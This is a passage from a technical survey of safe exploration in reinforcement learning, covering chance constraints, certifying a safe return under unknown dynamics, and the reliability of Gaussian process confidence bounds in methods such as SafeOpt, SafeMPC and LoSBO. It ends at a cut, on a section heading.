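Risk allocation can also be far too cautious, because it penalises an agent 50 times for staying in an unsafe area for 50 steps. Schmid and colleagues compared it with their own exact method on a simulated vehicle whose lowest-cost states were unsafe. With a required safety of 60%, the exact method found a policy with an average cost of 4,122, compared with 5,822 for risk allocation. In a fishery that had to keep its stock above a critical level for 100 steps with a probability of 75%, risk allocation found no acceptable policy. These low safety levels favour the exact method. Its advantage largely disappears when almost perfect safety is possible, as it often must be for a robot.

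### Keeping a record in the state

Schmid and colleagues' exact method adds one bit to the state, a flag that starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 at the first unsafe state. The probability that the whole trajectory is safe is the expected value of the flag at the end. The agent can therefore plan with an ordinary final reward of λ for finishing with the flag at 1, and the method searches for the λ that gives the required safety. If one value gives a policy with 85% safety and a slightly higher one gives 95%, the agent can reach 90% by tossing a fair coin before it starts to choose between the two policies. Schmid and colleagues prove that the result approaches the optimum and that each further step of the search halves the bound on the remaining error. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) uses a similar record and proves that such a mixture of policies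 attains the optimum.

*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) extends the idea to runs that never end. It assigns a cost of 1 to the first violation and 0 to later ones. A run has at most one first violation, so the expected total cost equals the probability of any violation. The problem with a trajectory-level constraint thus becomes an ordinary constrained MDP in which the expected total cost must not exceed ε.

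An agent can meet such a constraint forever only if its risk fades over time. Cordiano and colleagues show that this is possible even when disturbances have no upper limit. Suppose the expected squared distance from a target starts at 1 and halves at every step, and only states with a squared distance of at least 100 are unsafe. The risk at step t is then at most 0.01 · 0.5ᵗ, so the total over infinitely many steps is at most 2%. In many systems the disturbances don't fade, and the probability of staying safe forever is zero.

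The "learning" in their title refers to training a neural network offline on a known model. The same change of state could in principle help an agent that explores. OptPess-LP, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, keeps the expected cost of every policy it runs within a budget. If its states included the flag and only the first violation had a cost, it would keep each episode's risk of any violation below ε. The agent would have to notice every violation and start with a policy whose risk is known and below ε. Learning would also be slow. The regret bound is proportional to one divided by the safety margin, which is 0.005 when ε = 1% and the starting policy has a risk of 0.5%.

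Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget to the state instead of a flag. It starts at the full budget d and changes after every step according to

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − l(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ,

where l is the safety cost. Dividing by the discount factor γ keeps the remaining budget on the same scale as later costs. If z falls below zero, the agent's cost becomes infinite, so a policy with a finite expected cost must stay within the budget with probability 1. This is stricter than a chance constraint with any positive ε. If random moves make some risk unavoidable, no such policy exists and the theorem has nothing to say.

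In practice, Sootla and colleagues replace infinity with a large number, such as 200. They tested this with three standard learning algorithms on a pendulum with a budget of 30, using five seeds and 100 trajectories per seed. All the trajectories stayed within the budget, whereas some trajectories from methods that limit only the average cost exceeded it. On a harder navigation task, a few of the augmented agent's trajectories also exceeded the budget. When they hid the remaining budget from the agent in a double-pendulum task, it became too cautious and left much of the budget unused. They acknowledge that their method does not prevent violations during training, so it produces a safe policy without making the exploration safe.

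### Policies that fail on purpose

Under a chance constraint, the optimal policy can fail more often than necessary, because it uses the full allowed failure probability ε when failing has a lower cost than succeeding. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-step example. Doing nothing has cost 0 and always fails, while trying has cost 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 25%, the lowest-cost policy tosses a coin and tries only on heads.

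They found the same behaviour in a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with a probability of 60%. In the simplest of four environments, the standard policy's unsuccessful runs had an average cost of 0.96, compared with 16.38 for its successful runs, because the robot often gave up near the start. With their alternative, which counts only the cost of successful runs, the robot tried to reach the target every time, and the average cost of unsuccessful runs rose to 6.85. In an environment with scattered obstacles, the alternative also reduced the average cost of successful runs from 9.21 to 7.04.

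A 1% limit makes giving up less frequent but doesn't remove the incentive. The standard form suits minor violations, such as a room getting too warm. For a drone crash, the 2026 version is closer to what a user would want, because any battery saved no longer matters.

### Learning under a chance constraint

These planners know the probabilities of all moves. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) studies a learner that has to estimate them. The probability that the discounted total cost exceeds a budget d must be at most δ_c. The learner tracks the remaining budget and works backwards from the end. At each step, the chance of running out of budget is the average of the chances from the possible next states. The learner doesn't know the true average, so it uses the highest value consistent with its data. It also rounds costs up and the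 budget down, so its estimate errs toward overstating the risk.

The method needs only one confidence set for each state and action, and it uses this set for every policy and every remaining budget. As in SafeOpt's proof, a single event makes all the certificates valid together. The number of samples per state and action is at most of order

1/((1 − γ)³ a²) + 1/((1 − γ) m²),

apart from logarithmic factors and the number of possible next states, where a is the accuracy in reward and m is a safety margin. With γ = 0.9, a = 0.1 and m = 0.01, each term is 100,000. Lu and Yi prove that no learner can do with a smaller order of samples in the worst case. The first term is the usual price of learning without a chance constraint, so demanding safety over whole trajectories adds only the second.

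The guarantee covers the policy that the learner returns, but not the data collection. The learner samples every state and action, including unsafe ones, which is possible only in a simulator. A second algorithm by Lu and Yi learns from complete trajectories and tests its final policy before accepting it. With one constraint, a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the test takes about 74,000 new trajectories, during which the agent would be running an uncertified policy. Unlike SafeOpt, therefore, neither method guarantees safety during the trials themselves.

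### When a limit on the average is enough

Many algorithms for MDPs promise only that the expected total cost stays within a budget. Markov's inequality shows what this implies for single episodes. If X is never negative, then

P(X ≥ x) ≤ E[X] / x for any x > 0.

By Markov's inequality, the probability of at least one violation in an episode is at most the expected number of violations. Limiting the expected number to 0.01 per episode therefore keeps the risk of any violation at or below 1%. This is the union bound again, since the expected number of violations is the sum of the risks at each step.

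With a budget of 25 violations per episode, the inequality gives a limit of 2,500%, which rules nothing out. An agent could break the constraint 25 times in every episode and stay within the budget.

When costs vary in size, a budget on them can still limit how often severe accidents happen. SBSRL's budget of 15 on the energy lost in collisions means that at most 10% of episodes lose 150 or more.

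Discounting weakens the argument for long episodes. With γ = 0.99, a violation after 100 steps has a weight of 0.37, and one after 1,000 steps has a weight of 0.00004. A discounted budget of 0.01 limits the risk of a violation in the first 100 steps to about 2.7%, but it allows every episode to have a violation after 1,000 steps.

Even where Markov's inequality gives a useful limit, an agent that relies on it may be more cautious than necessary. Lu and Yi tested this on a simulated power grid with a battery, where the chance of a total overload above 0.3 had to be at most 15%. The inequality guarantees this if the expected total overload is at most 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045. The best policy under that limit earned a reward of 4.455, compared with 4.464 for the best policy under the chance constraint itself. Learning under the expected-overload limit also took much more data. The chance-constrained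 learner found the best policy in all 60 trials with 5,000 samples per state and action, while the learner that used the expected-overload limit found no acceptable policy with 10,000.

### Many episodes

A chance constraint applies afresh to every episode. If the learner's bounds are correct with probability 1 − δ and each episode then has a risk of at most ε, the chance of at least one violation in K episodes is at most δ + Kε. With δ = 5%, ε = 1% and 100 independent episodes, it can reach 65%. The algorithms differ in how many unsafe episodes their guarantees permit even when the bounds are correct:

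| Algorithm | What holds throughout learning if the bounds are correct | Unsafe episodes still permitted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Every trial is safe | None |
| SafeMDP, with deterministic moves | Every state on the path is safe | None |
| LSVI-NEW | Every step of every episode is safe | None |
| OptPess-LP, with a flag and ε = 1% | Every policy has a risk of at most 1% | About 1 in 100 |
| OptPess-LP, with a budget of 25 violations | Every policy has at most 25 expected violations | All |

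Keeping the total risk over 100 episodes near 1% requires a risk of about 0.01% per episode. Showing by testing that the risk is this low, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 episodes without a failure, 300 times the number planned. The risk bound therefore has to rest on assumptions about the environment, such as a known limit on how far a robot can slip.

Schmid and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that their formulation suits tasks that restart from the same state after every episode and in which violations after the first don't matter. This fits a fishery simulation better than a single drone, which would need a limit on the risk over its whole life. The drone could divide this limit between flights as SafeOpt divides δ between rounds, giving later flights ever smaller shares. But if the wind alone causes a crash in one flight out of 10,000, the shares can't fall below 0.01%,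 and the risk of a crash within 10,000 flights is 63% even if the drone has nothing left to learn.

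## Can a safe return be certified when the dynamics are unknown?

SafeMDP can plan a safe return because it knows exactly where each action leads. An agent without this knowledge has to rely on a model of the dynamics, the rule that gives the next state for each state and action. While the agent is still learning this rule, several versions of it fit the data, and a route that leads back safely under one version may lead to an unsafe state under another. Some researchers avoid the need for a route by relying on resets or on a safe action in every state. Others, who doubt that the agent can find a safe route alone, would have it ask a mentor. Several groups, mostly in control theory, have tried to certify a route anyway.

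### Two plausible models

Suppose cell 3 of the corridor now has two actions, a and b. In one plausible model, a leads back to cell 2 and b leads into cell 4, which is unsafe. In the other model, the effects of a and b are swapped. The agent knows that a way back from cell 3 exists, because there is one in both models. But neither action is safe in both models, so the agent cannot certify cell 3.

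The difference lies in the order of the quantifiers:

- For every plausible model f, there is a policy π that returns safely under f.
- There is a policy π that returns safely under every plausible model f.

The first statement is true of cell 3, but the second, which a certificate requires, is false. The order matters here because a wrong choice is irreversible. If a wrong choice merely left the agent in cell 3, "try a, then b" would work in both models, since the policy may react to what the agent observes.

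### Returning with a chosen probability

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) objects to the common assumption of ergodicity, which is that an agent can get from any state to any other. A helicopter that has crashed, for example, cannot fly home. Requiring a guaranteed return would be too strict, since a very unlucky sequence of events can break almost any machine. The paper therefore requires only that a return stays possible with a chosen probability q, called the safety level.

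The agent leaves its home state s₀ under an exploration policy, and at a random time T someone recalls it. The exploration policy is acceptable if there is one return policy for which

P( the return policy brings the agent from s_T back to s₀ ) ≥ q.

This probability accounts for both the agent's beliefs about the environment and random moves. If the agent thinks the two models of cell 3 are equally likely, its chance of returning from there is 50%. If it is 90% sure of the first model, it may enter the cell when the required safety level is 0.9, but not when it is 0.98.

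The condition applies to policies rather than states. Moldovan and Abbeel argue that a list of safe states or actions is not enough, because safety can depend on how often the agent visits those states or takes those actions. For example, an action with a small chance of leading into a trap may be acceptable if taken once but not if taken a thousand times.

They prove that deciding whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The proof starts from 3SAT, a logic puzzle where the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for a list of variables satisfies a set of conditions such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₅". Each condition becomes a room with three doors, and a door opens only if its part of the condition is true. A way home exists in some plausible environment only if one choice of values opens at least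 one door in every room, so finding out whether a way home exists solves the puzzle. The difficulty comes from variables that control doors in several rooms. But an agent that explores safely needs such connections, because they let it learn about a place before going there.

Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm avoids the hard problem by using a stricter condition that is easy to check. It replaces the uncertain environment with an average one and subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty. Suppose the agent must climb a step to get home and believes there is an 80% chance that the step is low enough. If it is too high, every attempt fails. In the average environment, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 regardless of earlier failures, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get home. The true probability is only 0.8. For this kind of uncertainty the penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per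 attempt, so the estimated probability v satisfies

v = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × v − 0.32,

which gives v = 0.6. The estimate doubles the risk of failure from 20% to 40%, but it errs on the safe side, and Moldovan and Abbeel prove that it always does. The algorithm first finds the return policy with the highest estimate and then the most informative exploration policy that meets the constraint. Both are standard planning problems.

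The method was tested on a simulated 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°, which made many descents irreversible. Each run lasted 15,000 steps.

| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, and even the most cautious of the others learned more than twice as much as it did. A rover that used the average environment without the penalty did as badly as the unconstrained one, although its nominal safety level was 0.98. At a safety level of 1, safe exploration was impossible.

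The rover makes a new plan after every step and treats its current state as the new home. A level of 0.98 therefore limits the risk in each plan, not over all 15,000 steps. Turchetta and colleagues claim that SafeMDP guarantees return in a similar way with less computation. When the map is known, there is only one model to check, so the order of the quantifiers doesn't matter.

### Regions that lead back to a goal

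Control theorists usually require a return under every model that the confidence bounds allow, so they don't need to say how likely each model is. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) does this with a Lyapunov function v, which gives every state a height. The height is zero at a goal state, such as a pendulum upright and at rest, and positive everywhere else. If a policy lowers the height at every step from every state in the region where v is at most c, except the goal itself, then a system that starts in this region never leaves it and eventually reaches the goal. The region is then part of the policy's region of attraction, the set of states from which the policy leads to the goal.

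The agent doesn't know the dynamics exactly, but it can use its Gaussian process to compute an upper bound u(x) on the height of the next state. If u(x) is below v(x) throughout the region, the policy leads downhill under every plausible model. The agent may also try an action that leads uphill, as long as the upper bound on the new height is at most c, because the policy brings it back from there.

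A computer cannot check infinitely many states, so the method checks a grid in which every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point. At each grid point it requires

u(x) < v(x) − L_Δ · τ,

where L_Δ limits how fast the change in height can vary between neighbouring states. With L_Δ = 5 and τ = 0.01, the policy must lower the height by more than 0.05 at every grid point checked. If each state variable ranges from 0 to 1 and distances along the axes add up, a regular grid needs 10,000 points for two variables and 1.6 billion for four. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest a grid that is finer only where necessary.

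The user must supply the Lyapunov function, the Lipschitz constants and an initial policy that works near the goal. The dynamics must be deterministic, although measurements can be noisy. Under these assumptions, Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified region lies inside the true region of attraction and no exploratory action takes the system out of the true region. The agent also eventually certifies everything that an observer with accuracy ε could certify from the same start.

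That last result assumes that the agent can reach and measure any state in the region. Resets to chosen states would make this possible. Without resets, the assumption is doubtful, because a policy that always leads to the goal may never pass through the state the agent wants to measure. The safety result doesn't depend on this assumption.

The only test was a simulated pendulum with too little torque to recover from large angles. The agent started with a model that had the wrong mass and no friction. It trained a neural network policy and used 50 measurements to enlarge its region, and the pendulum never fell. However, the experiment used a fixed confidence width of 2, as the SafeMDP experiment did, so the theorem's joint guarantee did not apply.

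### Planning the way home before every step

A pendulum has an obvious goal state to return to, but a car on a long drive should not have to head back to its starting point all the time. It only needs to be able to. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, build this into model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. Their algorithm, SafeMPC, starts with a backup controller and a safe region in which that controller can keep the system forever. For a car, this could be driving slowly in the middle of the lane. At each step it does the following:

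1. It looks for a plan of T steps that obeys the constraints and ends in the safe region under every plausible model.
2. If it finds one, it carries out the first step.
3. If not, it carries out the next step of the last plan it found, and switches to the backup controller when that plan ends.

The safety proof is by induction. The system starts in the safe region, where the backup controller works. After that, it takes a step only if a complete return plan already covers that step, so it stays safe even if it can't find a new plan. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system satisfies all its constraints at all times. In the corridor, SafeMPC would stay out of cell 3, because no plan from there ends in the safe region under both models.

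SafeMPC surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that contains every state the system could be in under any plausible model. The ellipsoids grow because each step adds new error and can magnify the old. Suppose each step adds an error of up to 0.1 and multiplies existing errors by 1.5. The total error can then reach 0.1 after one step, 0.81 after four and 1.32 after five. If the safe region extends a distance of 1 from the point the plan aims for, the agent can certify a return in four steps but not in five. A plan can slow this growth by including corrections for deviations along the way.

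Koller and colleagues saw this effect in a simulated pendulum. With a horizon of one step, the agent could barely leave the safe region. It learned most with four steps, but with five, the uncertainty at the end of the horizon made it too cautious. This was true both when they could restart the pendulum in any state and when it ran for 200 steps without a reset. They again used a confidence width of 2 instead of the theorem's. They concede that a suitable safe region and controller are hard to find for systems in general. They prove that the system stays safe, but not that it learns enough to perform well.

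### Learning without ever reaching the target

An exploring agent that doesn't know its dynamics has to visit a distant state to learn about it, but it can't steer there reliably until it has learned the dynamics. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) shows how to guarantee progress without resets.

Their agent looks for a policy that returns to a safe set under every plausible model and every possible disturbance. Under at least one of these models, the policy must also visit a state where the agent is very uncertain about the dynamics. If the agent gets close to that state, it can take an informative measurement. If it ends up far away, that model must have been wrong somewhere along the route, and the data from the route show the error.

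How uncertain the target must be depends on how errors grow. If the agent knew the dynamics along the route to within ε_c, and disturbances were at most η, the real path could differ from the planned one after H steps by at most

(ε_c + η)(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)),

where L is the most by which one step can magnify a deviation. With L = 1.2, H = 10, ε_c = 0.01 and no disturbances, this is about 0.26. If the uncertainty itself changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the agent must aim for a state with an uncertainty of at least 0.27 to be sure of a measurement where the uncertainty is at least 0.01. With disturbances of up to 0.01, the figure rises to 0.53. Noise therefore limits how thoroughly the agent can explore, however long it runs.

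Prajapat and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent is always safe and stops exploring after a finite number of rounds. By then, it can certify a counterpart to every policy that is safe with a margin ε and connected to its initial policies through other safe policies. A second algorithm, SageDynX, explores only where doing so could increase its reward. It replans as it moves and keeps a return plan available without having to carry it out. Its final policy earns nearly as much reward as the best such connected policy.

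SafeMDP assumes known dynamics and learns where the hazards are. SageDynX learns the dynamics but requires the user to specify all state and action constraints. An earlier method by some of the same researchers, *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024), learns the constraints without resets but needs exactly known dynamics. SageDynX also needs an initial safe set with a controller that keeps the system inside under all plausible models. Within this set, it must be possible to steer from any state to any other. The steering policy may differ from model to model, so this assumption is weaker than requiring one policy that works for every model. Safety doesn't depend on the steering assumption, because the agent carries out only policies that return under every plausible model. The reward theorem also requires the agent to know the dynamics inside the safe set to within ε_c.

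Prajapat and colleagues report that SageDynX quickly approached the best policy in car racing and drone navigation tasks without compromising safety. Like SBSRL, their implementation represents the plausible models by finitely many samples from a Gaussian process, which again raises the question of how many samples are enough.

### When no region contains every outcome

SageDynX can plan for every disturbance because disturbances have a known limit, but turbulence may not have one. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) also learns the chance of return. Its method runs a control, such as a fixed sequence of accelerations, many times and records how often the system is safe and how often it ends in a region from which it can be reset. A chemist, for example, may be able to restart a batch only before an irreversible reaction begins. The method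 tries a new control only if the lower confidence bounds on both probabilities are high enough. It needs one control known to be safe, one known to end in the reset region, and smooth dynamics.

The safety condition applies to each moment separately, not to the whole run. For sufficiently smooth dynamics, the theorem also requires the number of runs per control to grow like the cube of the number of controls. A learner that tries 100 controls would need a million runs of each, or 100 million in total, before constants and logarithmic factors. If 0.1% of runs may end outside the reset region, that allows up to 100,000 failed returns. The guarantee is therefore suitable only for a robot that someone can retrieve after a failed return.

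Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested their learner in a simulation with local turbulence, where stricter thresholds limited it to fewer controls. Under the strictest thresholds, 90% for both probabilities, its safety predictions for 1,000 random controls had a mean squared error of 0.70, compared with 0.002 without constraints. Much of this error probably comes from misclassifying safe controls as unsafe, because the learner's safety estimates fall towards zero for controls unlike any it has tried.

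### Where exploration stops

A better model enlarges the region in which an agent can act safely, and a larger region provides data for a better model. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, ask where this process ends. Their uncertain model lists, for each state and action, all the next states that are still possible. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs from which the agent can stay safe forever, whichever of these possibilities is true. Their algorithm, SEE, repeats two steps:

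1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Collect data throughout the zone, and remove every possibility that contradicts the data or the Lipschitz limit on the dynamics.

The zone can only grow, and the model can only become more precise. With finitely many states and actions, both stop changing after finitely many rounds and are then in equilibrium. The equilibrium zone may still be smaller than the largest zone under the true dynamics.

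The Lipschitz limit can resolve the problem of cell 3. Suppose the limit is 1.5, meaning that the same action taken in neighbouring cells leads to places at most 1.5 apart, and the agent has seen action a move it from cell 2 to cell 1. From cell 3, action a can then lead no further right than position 2.5, which rules out cell 4. Only the model in which a leads back remains, and the agent has learned this without entering cell 3. If the limit were 3, cell 4 would still be possible and the agent would have to stay out of cell 3. Yang and colleagues prove that some kind of continuity is necessary, because a zone that is already the largest under the current model can grow only if data from inside it rule out possibilities outside it.

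Removing every impossible transition is also NP-hard. SEE uses a simpler test that may leave some impossible transitions in the model, which makes the agent more cautious but not less safe.

In simulations, SEE never violated a constraint, but how far it explored depended heavily on the Lipschitz constant. When controlling the position and speed of a point on a line, it found the whole feasible zone with the true constant, 1.73, and with 1.90, but only 1% of the zone with 2.00. Too high a constant is safe, but raising it a little as a precaution may prevent nearly all exploration. On the same task, SEE also found almost nothing unless it knew the exact dynamics in a small area at the start. It found 52% of the true feasible zone on a pendulum and 96% on a vehicle steering around an obstacle.

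Yang and colleagues don't require the agent to be able to return. If cell 3 had an action known to keep the agent there safely, the one-way door could belong to a feasible zone, and an agent that went through it might never measure the other cells again. SEE can still collect data everywhere because the experimenter may start each run in any state. For a rover that gets only one run, the equilibrium is better understood as a limit on what it could learn, and the rover may learn less.

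### Deterministic moves and emergency stops

Some methods make a safe return easier to certify by restricting the environments they cover. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state and that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous. One exact observation then shows where an action leads from a given state, and continuity limits where it can lead from nearby states. The paper's guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability, and the paper reports tests of the algorithm on simulated navigation tasks. The assumption of determinism is plausible for a robot on a hard floor, but not on loose sand.

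Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent an emergency stop action instead. If the agent reaches a state where their algorithm, MASE, cannot certify any ordinary action, MASE uses the emergency stop, which ends the episode and resets the agent. MASE also penalizes the agent, so that in later episodes the agent learns to avoid such states before any violation occurs. The theoretical version of MASE guarantees safety with high probability and a nearly optimal policy. A practical version, which combines a Gaussian process for safety with deep reinforcement learning for reward, did better than earlier methods on simulated benchmarks and had no violations in training.

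In the corridor, MASE could enter cell 3 and use the emergency stop to return to the start without choosing between a and b. This would provide no new information about a and b. Bıyık and colleagues' assumptions can rule out a wrong model, but MASE doesn't have to identify the right one as long as the stop works in every possible model. The stop combines a safe action in every state with a reset. A prior policy such as SOOPER's can serve a similar purpose if it is safe from whatever state the agent has reached.

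Whether such an action exists depends on the machine. A slow-moving robot arm can freeze and a technician can put it back, but a drone that cuts its motors falls. A car needs room to brake, so it can make an emergency stop safely only if it has already certified the road ahead. SafeMPC computes this kind of return plan before every step.

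## Do the confidence bounds hold in high dimensions?

The safety proofs for SafeOpt, SafeMDP and SafeMPC all rely on the confidence bounds containing the true values. The bounds can be false if the user gave the learner a wrong number, even when there is only one parameter to tune. They can also be true but too wide to certify anything, which becomes more likely with every added dimension.

### What a Gaussian process bound needs

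SafeOpt-type algorithms use the interval μ(x) ± w · σ(x), so everything depends on the multiplier w. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a formula that follows from a 2013 doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori:

w = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of tried points, λ is the model's assumed noise variance, and R limits the size of the real noise, much as a standard deviation does. With this w, every interval contains the true value in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is over the noise alone, because the unknown function is fixed.

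B is an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how rough the function is from the kernel's point of view. The formal name is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm. For a function built as f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), its square is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The norm also limits how much the function can differ between two points:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √( k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′) )

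Suppose k(x, x) = 1 everywhere and two points have a kernel value of 0.9. The square root is then 0.447, so a function with values of 1 and −1 at these points has a norm of at least 2/0.447, or about 4.5. If the user picks a more slowly varying kernel, with a value of 0.99 for the same two points, the function has a norm of at least 14.1. A value of B can therefore be interpreted only with respect to a specific kernel.

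Half of ln det(I + K/λ) is the information that the measurements give about the function, and the information gain γₜ in SafeMDP's theorem is the largest value this can have after t measurements. With λ = 0.01, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 100 measurements at a single point give an information of 4.6 and a w of B + 3.9. If the 100 measurements are at points so far apart that the kernel between any two is nearly zero, the information is 231 and w is B + 21.6.

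### When B is wrong

If B is too low, the intervals are too narrow, and the learner may certify unsafe actions. It can detect the mistake only afterwards. In the example above, measurements of 1 and −1 show that B = 2 was too low, but by then the learner has already tried the second point, which may have been unsafe.

Fiedler and colleagues measured how often this happens. They generated 100 functions of one variable with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. The permitted failure probability was 1%.

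| Algorithm | Runs that never began exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, w = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The guarantee does not hold with B = 2.5. It is supposed to cover every function that satisfies the assumptions, and although the average failure rate is below the permitted 1%, the worst function failed in more than one run out of eight. The first row shows the constant width of two standard deviations that many robotics experiments have used.

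Setting B very high as a precaution doesn't work either. SafeOpt failed to start in two thirds of the runs when B was twice the correct value, and in almost a third even when B was correct. A user who sees no progress will therefore be tempted to lower B.

A wrong kernel causes similar failures. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with a kernel suited to a function that varied four times more slowly than the real one, and found violations in 12.57% of all runs. They also report 943 violations in 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. The worst function can't have a lower rate than the average, so at least one of the figures must be wrong, but both are far above 1%.

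The researchers could calculate the norms in these tests because they built the functions themselves, an advantage real users lack. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently derive B for a real machine from ordinary engineering knowledge. For example, an engineer may know how fast a motor's temperature can rise with voltage, but there is no known way to turn such facts into a limit on the norm.

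### Relying on a slope limit instead

Fiedler and colleagues' remedy, LoSBO, separates safety from the Gaussian process. It assumes that the user knows the Lipschitz constant L, which SafeOpt needs anyway, and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. After measuring y at x′, it certifies every x with

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

In the example with five actions, L is 0.5 and h is 0. Suppose the noise is at most 0.1 and the learner measures 0.75 at action 2. The true value there is at least 0.65, so the value at action 3 is at least 0.15 and action 3 is safe. If L and the noise limit are correct, this conclusion is certain and needs no δ. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which certified action to try. A poor model can waste trials but can't cause an unsafe one, so the user is free to tune w.

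The tradeoff is that LoSBO needs bounded noise, whereas the formula for w also allows normally distributed noise, which is unbounded. LoSBO also has no proof that it will find the best safely reachable action, because SafeOpt's proof relies on the model and the safety rule working together. It still performed best in the experiments.

The experiments do not show how well users can choose L, because Fiedler and colleagues computed it from the true functions on a fine grid and added 10%. They suggest that real users could take L from physics or a detailed simulator. This is more realistic than guessing a norm, but setting L too low is as dangerous as setting B too low. Estimating L from trials doesn't avoid the problem, since those trials would already have to be safe. CoLSafe-MDP, the algorithm of Murali and colleagues, also uses L in place of B, but in an MDP.

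### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, keep the norm but let the learner estimate it. In each round their algorithm does the following:

1. It generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, up to noise, and calculates their norms.
2. It discards the largest norms and sets B to the largest that remains.
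3. If this is higher than the previous estimate, it keeps the previous one.

A binomial formula determines how many norms the algorithm may discard, which is about 78 out of 1,000 with the settings in the experiments. The theorem then gives 99% confidence that B has at least a 90% chance of being no smaller than the true norm. A recurrent neural network also predicts the norm, but the algorithm uses this prediction only as a lower limit on B, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

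The safety guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. With δ = 0.01, all trials are safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%, and this bound holds with 99% confidence. Taken together, these figures allow about 12% of runs to be unsafe. Users could require a stronger guarantee, but the estimates would be larger and exploration slower.

The guarantee also assumes that the true function's norm behaves like one more independent draw from the distribution that produced the random norms. The user chooses that distribution, so they still have to guess what kinds of function are likely, even though they no longer have to guess B. In the experiments, each random function is a sum of 500 kernel terms with coefficients between −1 and 1. Before any data are taken into account, such a function has a typical norm of about √(500/3), or 13, if k(x, x) = 1. With coefficients between −2 and 2, the typical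 norm would be about 26.

Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that nobody can sample from nature's distribution and that their method is essentially Bayesian. They consider their assumption easier to interpret than the one in their earlier algorithm, *PACSBO* (2024), which required the random norms to exceed the true norm on average. The main advantage over SafeOpt is that data can correct a poor first guess of the norm. In a test with 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for only two. However, these functions suited the method because they were also random sums of kernel terms, with norms of at most 10.

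The algorithm also did well on tasks that were not built from kernels. It adapted simulator-trained policies to altered conditions, such as wind in a lunar-landing game, and improved the reward in all six tasks without a violation. SafeOpt often crashed the lander when given a low norm and mostly failed to explore when given a high one. On a real Furuta pendulum, the new algorithm improved a controller with two tuned parameters in 30 safe trials.

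*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) estimates the norm by extrapolation, without using random functions. The method calculates the norm of the smoothest function through a set of exact measurements, which is a lower bound on the true norm. As the points get denser, this bound rises towards the true norm at a rate that depends on the function's smoothness. The method fits a curve to the rise and extrapolates. If the squared norm is 80, then 90, then 95 as the spacing halves each time, the limit is 100 and the estimated norm is 10.

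This approach has a firmer theoretical basis than earlier extrapolations, but an exploring agent can't use it to get started because it needs noise-free measurements across the whole domain, including any unsafe parts. The function must also be somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. The approach suits cases where engineers can evaluate the function safely, such as when replacing a slow controller with a fast approximation. Even then, a finite number of measurements could miss a narrow spike.

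### From 363 standard deviations to 1.4

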